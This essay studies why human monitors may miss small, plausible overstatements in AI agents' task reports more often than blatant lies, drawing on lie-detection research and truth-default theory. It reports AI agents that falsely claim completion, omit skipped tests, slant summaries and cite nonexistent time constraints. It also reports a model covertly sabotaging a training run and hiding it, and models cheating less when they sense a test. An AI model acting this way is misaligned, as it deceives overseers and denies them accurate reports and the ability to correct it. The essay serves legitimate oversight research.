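# Why small, plausible AI deception may escape human oversight more than blatant lies

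## What is low-grade AI deception, and what does it mean to catch it?

AI systems built on large language models increasingly work as agents. A person gives the agent a task, and the agent works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, then returns the work with a written report. A human monitor then has to decide whether to accept the work. The monitor can seldom repeat the whole job, since that would use up the time the agent saved, so the decision depends heavily on the report.

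An AI's report can mislead by describing work as slightly more complete or certain than it is, in the terms the monitor expected to read. Worries about dishonest AI often focus instead on outright lies. Whether people miss these small overstatements more often than blatant lies is partly an old question, since psychologists have studied for decades how well people detect each other's lies. More recently, experimenters have begun asking people to judge AI statements.

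Low-grade AI deception is a small departure from the truth that fits what the reader expects. For example, a monitor asks a coding agent to change a program and then run the project's 40 automated tests, which check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent runs 38, skips two that are awkward to set up, and reports that all 40 passed. The deception would be blatant if the project had no tests, the monitor knew this, and the agent still reported that 40 had passed.

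### Deception, error and misleading truth

To deceive is to cause or sustain a false belief for some purpose other than informing. False statements, omissions and misleading truths can all do this. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) use almost the same definition in *AI Deception*, a survey of known cases, and do not require that an AI system literally have beliefs or goals. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in users and makes sense as the pursuit of something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing the user.

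Suppose the agent with the 40 checks writes "no check failed" because that sounds better than "two never ran". Every word is true, but the report is deceptive because the agent chose the better-sounding wording and left the monitor with a false belief. A fact-checker who tested the sentence alone would pass it. The agent can also report something false without being deceptive. If it misreads its own log and writes 40 where the log shows 38, it has made an honest error, because the wrong number served no aim. If the testing tool printed "40 passed" although two checks never started, and the agent repeated the line, it had every reason to believe the statement.

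Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, draws a similar line. It assesses truthfulness (asserting only what one believes) separately from non-deception (not creating false impressions, for instance through framing), according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card describes a developer's tests of a model.

### Why intent is hard to establish

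If a human colleague misled us, we would ask whether they meant to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why that question is difficult to apply to an AI system, starting with examples from animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false, and only this last case is the strategic deception that most worries safety researchers.

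Some cases are hard to classify as either reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or deliberate deception, like a poker player's bluff. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have some idea of what its owner believes, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation. An AI agent that writes "all checks passed" may also be acting from habit. If training rewarded reports of success, the agent may write the phrase at the end of a task without considering the monitor at all.

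Tests of AI honesty add further ambiguities. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but added stage directions, which suggests to Smith and colleagues that it took the prompt for a fiction exercise. In another of their experiments, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini usually kept to that identity even after the experimenters told it to stop role-playing. The prompt may have changed what the model took to be true, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was sincere.

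One way around the problem is to set aside the question of intent and look only for known falsehoods, where the system states the opposite of what it believes. These are easier to produce in experiments. But the experimenter still has to find out what the system believes, and questioning the system is least reliable when it is keeping up a lie.

Sometimes there is better evidence of intent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ordinary mistakes from knowing misconduct by considering what a model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. In one simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and planted a file of zeros so that the training run did nothing the team intended. Its reasoning included a plan to "intervene subtly". Its summary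 then reported a successful run with stable training and left out the planted file. The model disclosed what it had done only when the project lead asked whether the summary omitted any local changes. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Because the researchers were searching for failures, that figure does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but the case shows that much of the evidence for intent can lie outside the text a monitor normally reads.

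The monitor only has to decide whether to accept or reject the code. If two checks never ran, two parts of the program are untested, whether the agent deliberately misreported the checks, miscounted, or trusted a faulty tool. The monitor therefore has good reason to catch the false statement whatever its cause. The cause matters for deciding what to do next. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure and train away a habit such as flattery with ordinary methods, while a system that deceives strategically might try to defeat the measurement.

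### Two things the word "blatant" runs together

People call a lie blatant because it is far from the truth, or because the listener can see that it contradicts what they already know. These often go together, but a lie can have one trait without the other. In each cell of the table below, the agent sends the monitor the same sentence, "All 40 checks ran and passed."

| | Fits what the monitor expects | Conflicts with what the monitor knows or expects |
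|---|---|---|
| **Small departure from the truth** | Two checks did not run. The monitor has no reason to expect trouble. *(low-grade deception)* | Two checks did not run. Both need a server that the monitor knows is down today. |
| **Large departure from the truth** | None of the checks ran. They have passed every day for a month. | The project has no checks, and the monitor knows it. *(blatant lie)* |

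The sentence is the same throughout, so its wording cannot determine how blatant a lie is. The rows differ in how far the claim is from the facts. The columns differ in prior plausibility, which is how probable the claim seemed to the reader before the agent made it.

A large falsehood can be plausible. Park and colleagues describe Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy* against people. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues rightly call this a bald-faced lie, but to a player who thought Cicero was human, it was an ordinary excuse.

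The two off-diagonal cells matter because an experiment that compares only low-grade deception with blatant lies changes both things at once, so a difference in detection could come from either. Both things also tend to change together outside the laboratory, because a large departure tends to leave more traces for the monitor to notice, such as a missing log or a test run that finished too quickly. A small departure can still cause serious harm, for example if the two skipped checks are the only ones that cover payments.

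### What one heavy user of agents found

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes misleading reports from AI agents in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). In his experience, agents oversell their work, play down problems or leave them out, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way, but their output on very hard tasks was often extremely misleading.

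One of his cases resembles the 40 checks. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added none of the interruption points in the plan and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. The agent's report truthfully described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, but it gave little hint that the conversion had not happened. On another occasion, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported the task as done even though the script had printed errors.

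When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not. To stop agents from quitting early, he made them output a fixed sentence saying they had gone through an entire checklist. Sometimes, though, an agent output the sentence without having done so, which he considers clearly a lie. Agents also responded better to people than to other AI systems. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they often cited time constraints that did not exist.

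A second AI, told to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups, gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work. In harder cases, the write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact type of cheating. Runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less, so the reviewers' ratings tracked real progress poorly. Once he had a model merge several solutions to a problem, one of which cheated brazenly. A close reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the summary did not flag it. When he asked directly, the model immediately said that the solution had cheated.

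This comes mostly from one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and impressions he gathered from others, and he gives few counts. He used agents near the limit of their ability, often in long unsupervised runs and on work that is hard to check. He expects much less trouble for people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

Limited ability could also explain much of this behavior. An agent deep into a long task may lose track of what it has done, and a model cannot report a flaw it fails to notice. Greenblatt concedes that for many of his examples he cannot tell a failure of ability from a failure of alignment. He offers two observations against the innocent explanation. Agents tended to skip the harder parts, where failure would not show, and they acknowledged the gap as soon as he asked. The acknowledgement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direct question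 also gives the agent a new task of going back over the work to find what is missing. An agent might do that well without having been aware of the gap when it wrote its report.

He suspects that training has given current models many habits that favour apparent success, because graders could not tell it from real success when the work was hard to check. He does not claim that the models scheme against their developers, and people who call current models well aligned often mean that they do not.

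He was fairly hopeful, putting about 70% on the behaviour being greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about 45% on it virtually disappearing. These estimates were for tasks as hard for the models of that time as current tasks were for current models. He was much less sure about overselling than about stopping early, and he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

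### What has changed in later models

Anthropic's own measurements have moved toward that forecast. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the company used a classifier to screen training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. The classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 in the environments those two models shared. But Anthropic built it to flag only clear-cut cases, so it might well miss a phrase like "additive approach."

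Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model and scored intentional deception, important omissions and false claims of completion separately. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than earlier models, but its scores for deception and omissions were broadly similar to those of other recent releases. Anthropic acknowledges limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together, the conditions in which Greenblatt saw the most trouble.

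A model's measured rate of dishonesty can shift more than a hundredfold depending on the choice of tasks and the threshold for calling a summary dishonest. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 65.2% of cases on one test, compared with 4.6% for the newer Fable 5. The training-episode classifier flagged Sonnet 4.6 in only 0.46% of episodes. Reports from daily use are less favorable than the trend toward lower rates. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions, describes a model that skipped verification steps that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

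In September, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's simulated audit. Two months later, peralice (2026) tested the next release on tasks with tempting shortcuts in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of them. When automatic graders did report cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders because the model's account of its solutions was so convincing. On closer inspection, the model had reported numbers that differed slightly but materially from those in its code. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. This small episode has the same structure as the 40 checks, and it nearly misled an evaluator who was looking for cheating.

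That test raised a further doubt about audits. On one task, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but made little difference for Fable 5.1. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high for internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on it, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has said little about how much this changes the results. Overall, the decline in false completion claims is probably real, at least on tasks like those Anthropic tests, but there is much less sign of progress on omissions and slanted summaries.

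### How to count what a monitor catches

A monitor who flags every report will catch every deceptive one, so the number of catches alone is a poor measure. The hit rate is the share of deceptive reports that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest reports flagged. Here are invented counts for three monitors who each read 100 deceptive and 100 honest reports.

| Monitor | Deceptive reports flagged | Honest reports flagged | Correct decisions out of 200 |
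|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 30 | 10 | 120 |
| Suspicious | 60 | 31 | 129 |
| Discerning | 60 | 10 | 150 |

The suspicious monitor catches twice as many deceptive reports as the reluctant one, but mostly by accusing more freely. Discrimination is how well a monitor separates deceptive from honest reports, apart from any general readiness to accuse. Signal detection theory, the usual statistical treatment, measures it as

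d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The reluctant and suspicious monitors both come out at about 0.75, and the discerning monitor at about 1.53. Accuracy alone, such as the figure of roughly 54% that recurs in research on human lie detection, blurs this distinction.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate of deception, the share of a speaker's statements that are deceptive. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are deceptive. A monitor who accepts every report is right 98% of the time but catches no deception. The discerning monitor flags 12 of the 20 deceptive reports and 98 of the 980 honest ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct. Even so, a flag from that monitor is decent evidence of deception. Its likelihood ratio is 6, meaning the monitor is six times as likely to flag a deceptive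 report as an honest one.

A flag on an honest mistake counts as a false alarm in this scheme, even if it helps a monitor find two untested parts of a program. Studies that score the detection of any false statement measure something slightly different from the detection of deception.

Even a careful monitor may be unable to detect deception from the wording of a report. The agent that skipped two of the 40 checks writes the same sentence as an honest agent that ran them all. A monitor who has only that sentence must flag both agents at the same rate, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and d′ is zero. The sentence is also the same in the blatant version, but the monitor recognizes the lie because they know the project has no checks. To catch the two skipped checks, the monitor needs evidence beyond the sentence, such as the log or the answer to a direct question.

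## How well do people detect lies told by other people?

Speech can contain cues to a lie that a written report lacks, such as a rising voice or a halting delivery. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments to find out how much these cues help people detect lies. Usually, some participants (the senders) lie or tell the truth as instructed, and others (the judges) decide which statements were lies. The judges do only slightly better than chance.

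### The 54% figure

The standard estimate comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. It covers 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. The judges decided in real time, without training or aids such as a polygraph, and did not already know the speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements by 16 different people, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds.

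On average, judges classified 54% of statements correctly. They did better on truths, at 61%, than on lies, at 47%. For 100 lies and 100 truths, that gives these counts:

| | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a lie | 47 | 39 |
| Judged to be true | 53 | 61 |

The average judge catches 47 of 100 lies, three fewer than someone guessing by coin toss would, but mistakes only 39 of 100 truths for lies, compared with 50 for the guesser. The judge's small overall advantage therefore comes entirely from judging truths more accurately, which fits a general tendency to believe people.

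The table also shows how strongly an accusation indicates a lie. The likelihood ratio is 0.47 divided by 0.39, or about 1.2, compared with 6 for the discerning monitor in the previous section. If half of all statements are lies, an accusation raises the probability of a lie from 50% to about 55%. Bond and DePaulo found a similar figure by counting directly, with 55.8% of accusations correct in samples with equal numbers of lies and truths. If only 20 statements in 1,000 were lies, an accusation would raise the probability from 2% to about 2.4%.

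A judge's acceptance of a statement is equally weak evidence that it is true. Judges accept 53% of lies and 61% of truths, so if a statement had a 50% chance of being a lie beforehand, it still has a 46% chance after a judge accepts it.

These results vary little between studies. Of the 292 groups of judges who classified statements as either lies or truths, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60% accuracy, and the best reached 73%. The extreme scores came from studies with few judgments. In the largest study, with 10,304 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo conclude that when a researcher reports 70% accuracy, random variation is the most likely explanation.

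Studies differed in how readily judges accused people of lying. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53). The reluctant and suspicious monitors in the previous section differed in the same way.

People detect lies slightly better under some conditions. Judges who watched video without sound scored about 50.5%, while those who could hear the speaker scored 53% or 54%. Reading a transcript worked about as well as listening. Lies were slightly harder to detect when speakers had time to prepare. Judges with some earlier exposure to a speaker scored about 56%, against 52% for those with none, in experiments that compared the two directly.

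### How near-chance accuracy can be a medium-sized effect

Bond and DePaulo also report a standardized effect of about 0.40, which describes the same small gap as the 54% accuracy figure, even though it is larger than roughly 60% of the effects in a collection of 474 research literatures in social psychology.

Judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a gap of eight percentage points. A standardized effect divides this gap by a standard deviation, which here measures how much scores vary from judge to judge. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 8/20, or 0.40.

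A good part of such a spread is luck. In a typical study, each judge sees only about eight lies. If judges tossed a coin for each one, the share of lies they believed would have a standard deviation of nearly 18 percentage points. On a longer test, luck would average out and the spread would shrink, so the standardized effect would grow even though individual judgments were no more accurate.

The measure d′ from the previous section avoids this problem because it describes how far apart lies and truths are for a single judgment. Its average across the studies was 0.24, compared with about 0.75 for even the reluctant monitor in the invented example.

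Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) point out in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* that 54% accuracy should still not be treated as chance. People do pick up something from a liar's words and manner, and the advantage is clear over thousands of judgments. But it is almost no help to someone deciding whether to believe one particular statement.

### Are some people much better at it?

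People appear to differ little in their ability to detect lies, so the 54% average probably doesn't reflect a mix of a few gifted lie detectors and many poor ones. Levine and his co-authors reanalysed an experiment in which fifty people each answered eight short questions, on subjects such as their favourite holiday destination or their parents' jobs, and lied in about half of their answers. The participants then judged one another, each making nearly 400 judgments. Their accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of only three points. With that many judgments each, equally skilled judges would show a standard deviation of about 2.5 points by luck alone.

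Bond and DePaulo had found the same pattern in a second meta-analysis, published in 2008. Judges barely differed in accuracy, but senders varied much more. Levine and colleagues report that Bond and DePaulo estimated the standard deviation for senders to be about seven times that for judges. Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying, and others seem shifty even when they tell the truth. Success therefore depends much more on who is speaking than on who is judging. A human monitor who reads reports from one AI model all day is in effect judging a single sender, so an average over thousands of different speakers may not predict that monitor's accuracy well.

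Professional experience does not seem to help either. The studies in the 2006 meta-analysis included 2,842 people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 comparisons, professionals and lay people judged the same statements. The professionals did very slightly worse (standardized difference −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055), so any advantage they have is probably tiny. When Bond and DePaulo compared separate studies instead, professionals appeared about one percentage point more accurate, but adjusting for other differences between the studies removed most of that gap.

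In these tests, the professionals had to decide from the statement alone. Normally, an auditor who doubts a manager's account can ask for the invoices, and a detective can look for a witness. The poor scores show that they struggle to spot lies from a statement alone, but are only weak evidence of how well they investigate.

### Wrong beliefs or weak cues?

Researchers have offered two explanations for poor lie detection. People may attend to the wrong cues, or lies may produce hardly any useful ones. Cues are observable features of a statement or its delivery that differ between honest and deceptive speakers, or that people believe differ.

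There is good evidence that people hold wrong beliefs about the signs of lying and that valid signs are scarce. When researchers asked people in 58 countries about these signs, the most common answer in 51 of the countries involved the liar's gaze. Looking away is not a valid sign. In an earlier meta-analysis, DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no connection with deception.

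In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tried to determine which problem matters more. They suspected that people cannot accurately report how they judge whether someone is lying, so they studied the judgments themselves in four meta-analyses.

They first measured how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with being judged a liar, across 153 groups of senders. Avoiding eye contact mattered less than the surveys would suggest. The correlation between eye contact and being judged a liar was only −0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Seeming incompetent was a much stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.59 between apparent competence and being judged a liar.

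Next, they compared the cues that predict verdicts with those that predict actual lying. If people relied on the wrong signs, the two should be only weakly correlated, but across 57 cues the correlation was 0.59. Judges did give most cues too much weight, since the average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with verdicts but only 0.09 with lying. Still, Hartwig and Bond found no case in which judges mistook a sign of honesty for a sign of lying, or the reverse.

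Those two sets of correlations came largely from different studies, which could have distorted the comparison, so their third meta-analysis used only 25 groups of senders for whom researchers had measured both. The agreement was stronger, at 0.72, but it varied widely and was negative in three groups.

The last step considered many cues together. It used the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that treats a judgment as an inference from imperfect cues. Under a simplifying assumption, accuracy is the product of three correlations:

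accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how closely the two sets of predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Hartwig and Bond set these numbers beside an earlier synthesis by Karelaia and Hogarth, which covered 249 studies of human judgment on other subjects.

| | Judging lies | Judging other things |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| How well cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.80 |
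| How well cues predict verdicts | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| How closely the predictions match | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The cues to lying are unusually poor compared with the cues people use to judge other subjects. If judges weighted the existing cues perfectly, raising the match from 0.93 to 1, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If the cues were as informative as they are for other subjects, at 0.80, accuracy would reach about 0.47 with no change in the judges.

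The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond inferred it from the other three numbers, which come from different collections of studies. They also assumed that whatever the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about verdicts. When they instead used a more realistic value from research on other judgments, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even if the match is only 0.73, making it perfect would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so weak cues remain the larger problem.

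The cues may be weaker still. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, which uses simulations to examine research on cues, concludes that publication bias and small, underpowered studies may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. That would support the weak-cue explanation, but it would also cast doubt on Hartwig and Bond's calculation. If the true value were below about 0.33 instead of 0.36, the formula would require a match greater than 1, which is impossible. I therefore trust the ranking of the two problems more than the exact numbers.

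### What training can add

If judges already use roughly the right cues, teaching them about cues should help only a little. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. Training improved accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations. On a typical test of 16 statements, where chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, that gain would be roughly four percentage points.

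In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained judges caught more lies (an improvement of 0.42) and did about as well as before on truths (0.06), so the gain from training does not seem to come merely from making people more suspicious. Courses on what people say had larger effects than courses that taught body language or gave feedback on past verdicts.

Hartwig and Bond are more sceptical about the value of lessons. They cite an experiment in which judges improved slightly whether they learned real cues or bogus ones, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from paying closer attention. Closer attention doesn't easily explain why courses on content work better, unless those courses were also longer or more engaging. The cues taught and closer attention probably both matter, but neither makes a poor lie detector into a good one.

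Hartwig and Bond think it more promising to make liars easier to tell apart from honest people. In one study they describe, interviewers asked people to tell their stories in reverse order, on the theory that liars already have more to keep in mind. This made the differences between liars and truth-tellers more pronounced, so judges became more accurate even though they understood lying no better than before.

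### What the experiments leave out

The 54% figure applies to an unusual situation in which the judge hears a stranger for about a minute, cannot check the claim and must give a verdict at once. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies this way. Bond and DePaulo note that when researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most described physical evidence or information from other people, which often took days, weeks or months to emerge.

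The lies are unusual too. Experimenters tell participants when to lie, including people who would normally refuse, so whether someone lies doesn't depend on their character or motives. In most of these studies, nobody presses the liars for details or is likely to produce a document that proves them wrong. Liars who expected either might behave differently.

In 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half of the statements were lies, a proportion few people encounter in ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data taking this into account. Judges in the experiments also have to consider whether each statement is a lie, which people might never do in ordinary conversation.

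Researchers have rarely varied the size or plausibility of a lie, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for comparing low-grade deception with blatant lies. Bond and DePaulo recorded the medium, the sender's motivation and preparation, the judge's expertise and several other features of each study, but not how far the lies departed from the truth or how plausible they sounded. *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (2026) is a recent exception on size, as it varies how much a speaker leaves out. But it examines the effect on verbal cues, not whether a judge notices the omission.

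Most laboratory lies probably sound plausible. If a stranger names Portugal as a favourite holiday destination when the true answer is Greece, the judge has no reason to find Portugal the less likely answer. In the terms of the earlier table, such a lie can be far from the truth and still fit what the judge expects.

Blatant lies hardly appear in this research, partly because researchers exclude them. In the experiment with 50 participants, some judges were friends of the senders and already knew the true answers. These judges marked those verdicts with an asterisk, and the researchers discarded all 252.

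## What makes people start to doubt a speaker?

Judges in lie-detection experiments have to consider whether each speaker is lying, but listeners in ordinary conversation may never think to ask. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built truth-default theory around this difference. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of confederates, assistants who pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is near zero, compared with 54% in lie-detection experiments.

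The participants fooled by a confederate are in the truth-default, a state in which people accept what they hear without considering that it may be deceptive. A judge in a lie-detection experiment has left that state but usually still shows truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements honest than actually are. An overseer of AI systems could be in either position. A human monitor who reads a report to find out what to do next may never ask whether it is true, while one who reads it to approve or reject it has at least considered the question.

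### From belief to accusation

According to the theory, a listener begins by passively accepting what a speaker says, and continues to do so until something prompts doubt. Levine calls such prompts triggers and lists five main kinds:

- an apparent motive to deceive
- behaviour that seems dishonest
- a message that contradicts itself
- a conflict between the message and what the listener knows
- a warning from a third party

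Motive matters because people typically deceive only when the truth interferes with their goals, as *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes in summarizing the theory.

A listener becomes suspicious only if a trigger, or several together, is strong enough to cross a threshold. They then start to look for evidence or search their memory for it, and they judge the statement deceptive only if the evidence crosses a further threshold. If it falls short, they may remain suspicious or go back to believing the speaker. If they find good evidence of honesty, they may actively conclude that the speaker told the truth. All this can happen long after the conversation, which fits the finding that people usually discover lies days or months later, from documents or other people.

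Suppose the agent from the earlier example skips two of 40 tests and reports that all 40 passed. The test run takes nine minutes instead of the usual ten, which most monitors would not notice. One who did might become suspicious, then remember that the machine is sometimes faster in the morning and believe the report again without opening the log. Another might open the log, find 38 results, and decide that the agent had miscounted, catching the false statement without judging it deceptive.

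The tests of Fable 5.2 described earlier followed a similar pattern. The graders' reports of cheating were a third-party warning, but the evaluator kept believing the model until the code was examined more closely.

### Which triggers a small overstatement leaves untouched

The table goes through the five triggers for the same sentence, "All 40 tests ran and passed," in its low-grade and blatant versions.

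| Trigger | Two tests skipped, and the monitor expects no trouble | No tests exist, and the monitor knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent motive | Training may have rewarded reports of success | The same |
| Odd behaviour | None, since the sentence reads like an honest report | None, since it is the same sentence |
| Self-contradiction | Only if the report elsewhere gives a count of 38 | Only if the report elsewhere mentions that there are no tests |
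| Conflict with known facts | None until the monitor opens the log | Immediate |
| Third-party warning | Only from someone who has examined this run | Possible from anyone who knows the project |

The difference between the two cases comes almost entirely from what the monitor already knows, with a small part from what other people know and none from motive or behaviour. The theory therefore supports the idea that low-grade deception attracts less suspicion than a blatant lie. It does so because low-grade deception fits the monitor's expectations, not because it is small. If the monitor knows that the server needed for the two skipped tests is down, the same small misstatement triggers suspicion at once. Size matters only indirectly, because a large departure tends to leave more traces.

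Motive is hard to use as a trigger for doubt when the speaker is an AI system. A monitor who believes that training rewards the appearance of success has reason to doubt every report the agent writes, including the honest ones. This belief might keep the monitor generally alert, but it doesn't help the monitor choose which report to check.

### Why accuracy depends on how often people lie

In the experiments described in the previous section, judges were right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Levine and his colleagues call this gap the veracity effect: whether a judge gets a statement right depends heavily on whether the statement is true. It follows from truth bias, since anyone who leans towards believing will do better on truths. Hee Sun Park and Levine turned the point into a formula:

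accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

If a judge correctly identifies 61% of truths and 47% of lies, overall accuracy with equal numbers of each is 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.5, the familiar 54%. If only 2% of statements are lies, accuracy rises to 0.61 × 0.98 + 0.47 × 0.02, or about 61%, even though the judge is no better at telling lies from truths.

If 20 of 1,000 statements were lies, that judge would still make about 382 wrong accusations and 9 right ones. The table compares this judge with someone who believes everything. Its last row uses roughly the rate of dishonest summaries that one test found for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

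| Share of lies | Typical judge's accuracy | Share of the judge's accusations that are right | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 2.4% | 98% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 65% | 52% | 69% | 35% |

According to truth-default theory, presuming honesty makes sense because, when lies are rare, a listener who believes everything is right far more often than one who tries to judge each statement. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* describes the theory as predicting accuracy near 100% in settings with very little deception, which a listener can reach simply by accepting everything.

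Overall accuracy weights missed lies and false accusations equally, though they are seldom equally bad. At a 2% rate of lying, the typical judge makes about 41 false accusations for each lie caught. That is still worthwhile if catching one deceptive report prevents harm more than 41 times as great as the burden of checking an honest one. A monitor might reasonably accept that ratio for a payment system but not for a draft email. Levine similarly recommends trust where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where deception is common or dangerous.

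Experiments support the formula. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest speakers in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line as honesty became more common, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. Some of this is arithmetic, because any judge who does better on truths will score higher when there are more of them. But the straight line also suggests that judges stayed about equally ready to believe as the proportions changed, since growing more trusting or more suspicious would have made the line curve.

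The formula also changes how to read the older research. The 54% average comes mostly from groups that judged equal numbers of lies and truths, but accuracy rises linearly from 47% when everyone lies to 61% when nobody does. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* re-examines the 2006 meta-analysis using truth-default theory. For oversight, the separate rates for lies and truths are more useful than the average because a monitor can combine them with an estimate of how often a particular agent misreports.

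### Belief as an educated guess

The psychologist Chris Street (2015) proposes in *ALIED* that people are adaptive lie detectors who use whatever information is available, rather than having a built-in default to believe. Some of this information, which Street calls individuating, concerns the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false. Other information is general, such as knowing that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often don't. The less the individuating information reveals, the more people rely on the general kind. Since most everyday statements are honest and most signs of lying are weak, people usually guess that a speaker is truthful. On this account, truth bias is a sensible guess under uncertainty.

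Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, involves the same kind of trade-off. It multiplies the prior odds that a statement is deceptive by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Street describes simple rules of thumb rather than this calculation, and expects a linear model to capture how people balance the two kinds of information. Still, Bayes's rule shows why believing can be reasonable. If 2% of an agent's reports are deceptive, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so evidence would have to be 49 times as probable from a deceptive report as from an honest one to make deception as likely as not. The sentence "All 40 tests ran and passed" is about equally probable from both, so a perfectly rational monitor with no other evidence would believe it.

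Truth-default theory and the adaptive account predict the same behaviour in many situations, but they differ when people expect lies. On Street's adaptive account, a listener who believes that most speakers in some setting lie, and who has no better evidence, should lean towards disbelief. Accuracy would then rise as lies became more common, whereas with a fixed truth-default it would fall, which is the usual pattern. Street cites studies in which police officers, who expect lies, showed a bias towards disbelief. But Levine writes on his web page, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that he has never seen such a bias in his own data, even among participants he had made highly suspicious.

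These findings can be reconciled. An experimenter's hint that someone may be lying is a weaker reason for doubt than years of interviewing suspects. Street suggests that people may combine such a hint with their long experience of honest speakers, which would reduce their truth bias without reversing it. Both theories would then predict laboratory results like Levine's.

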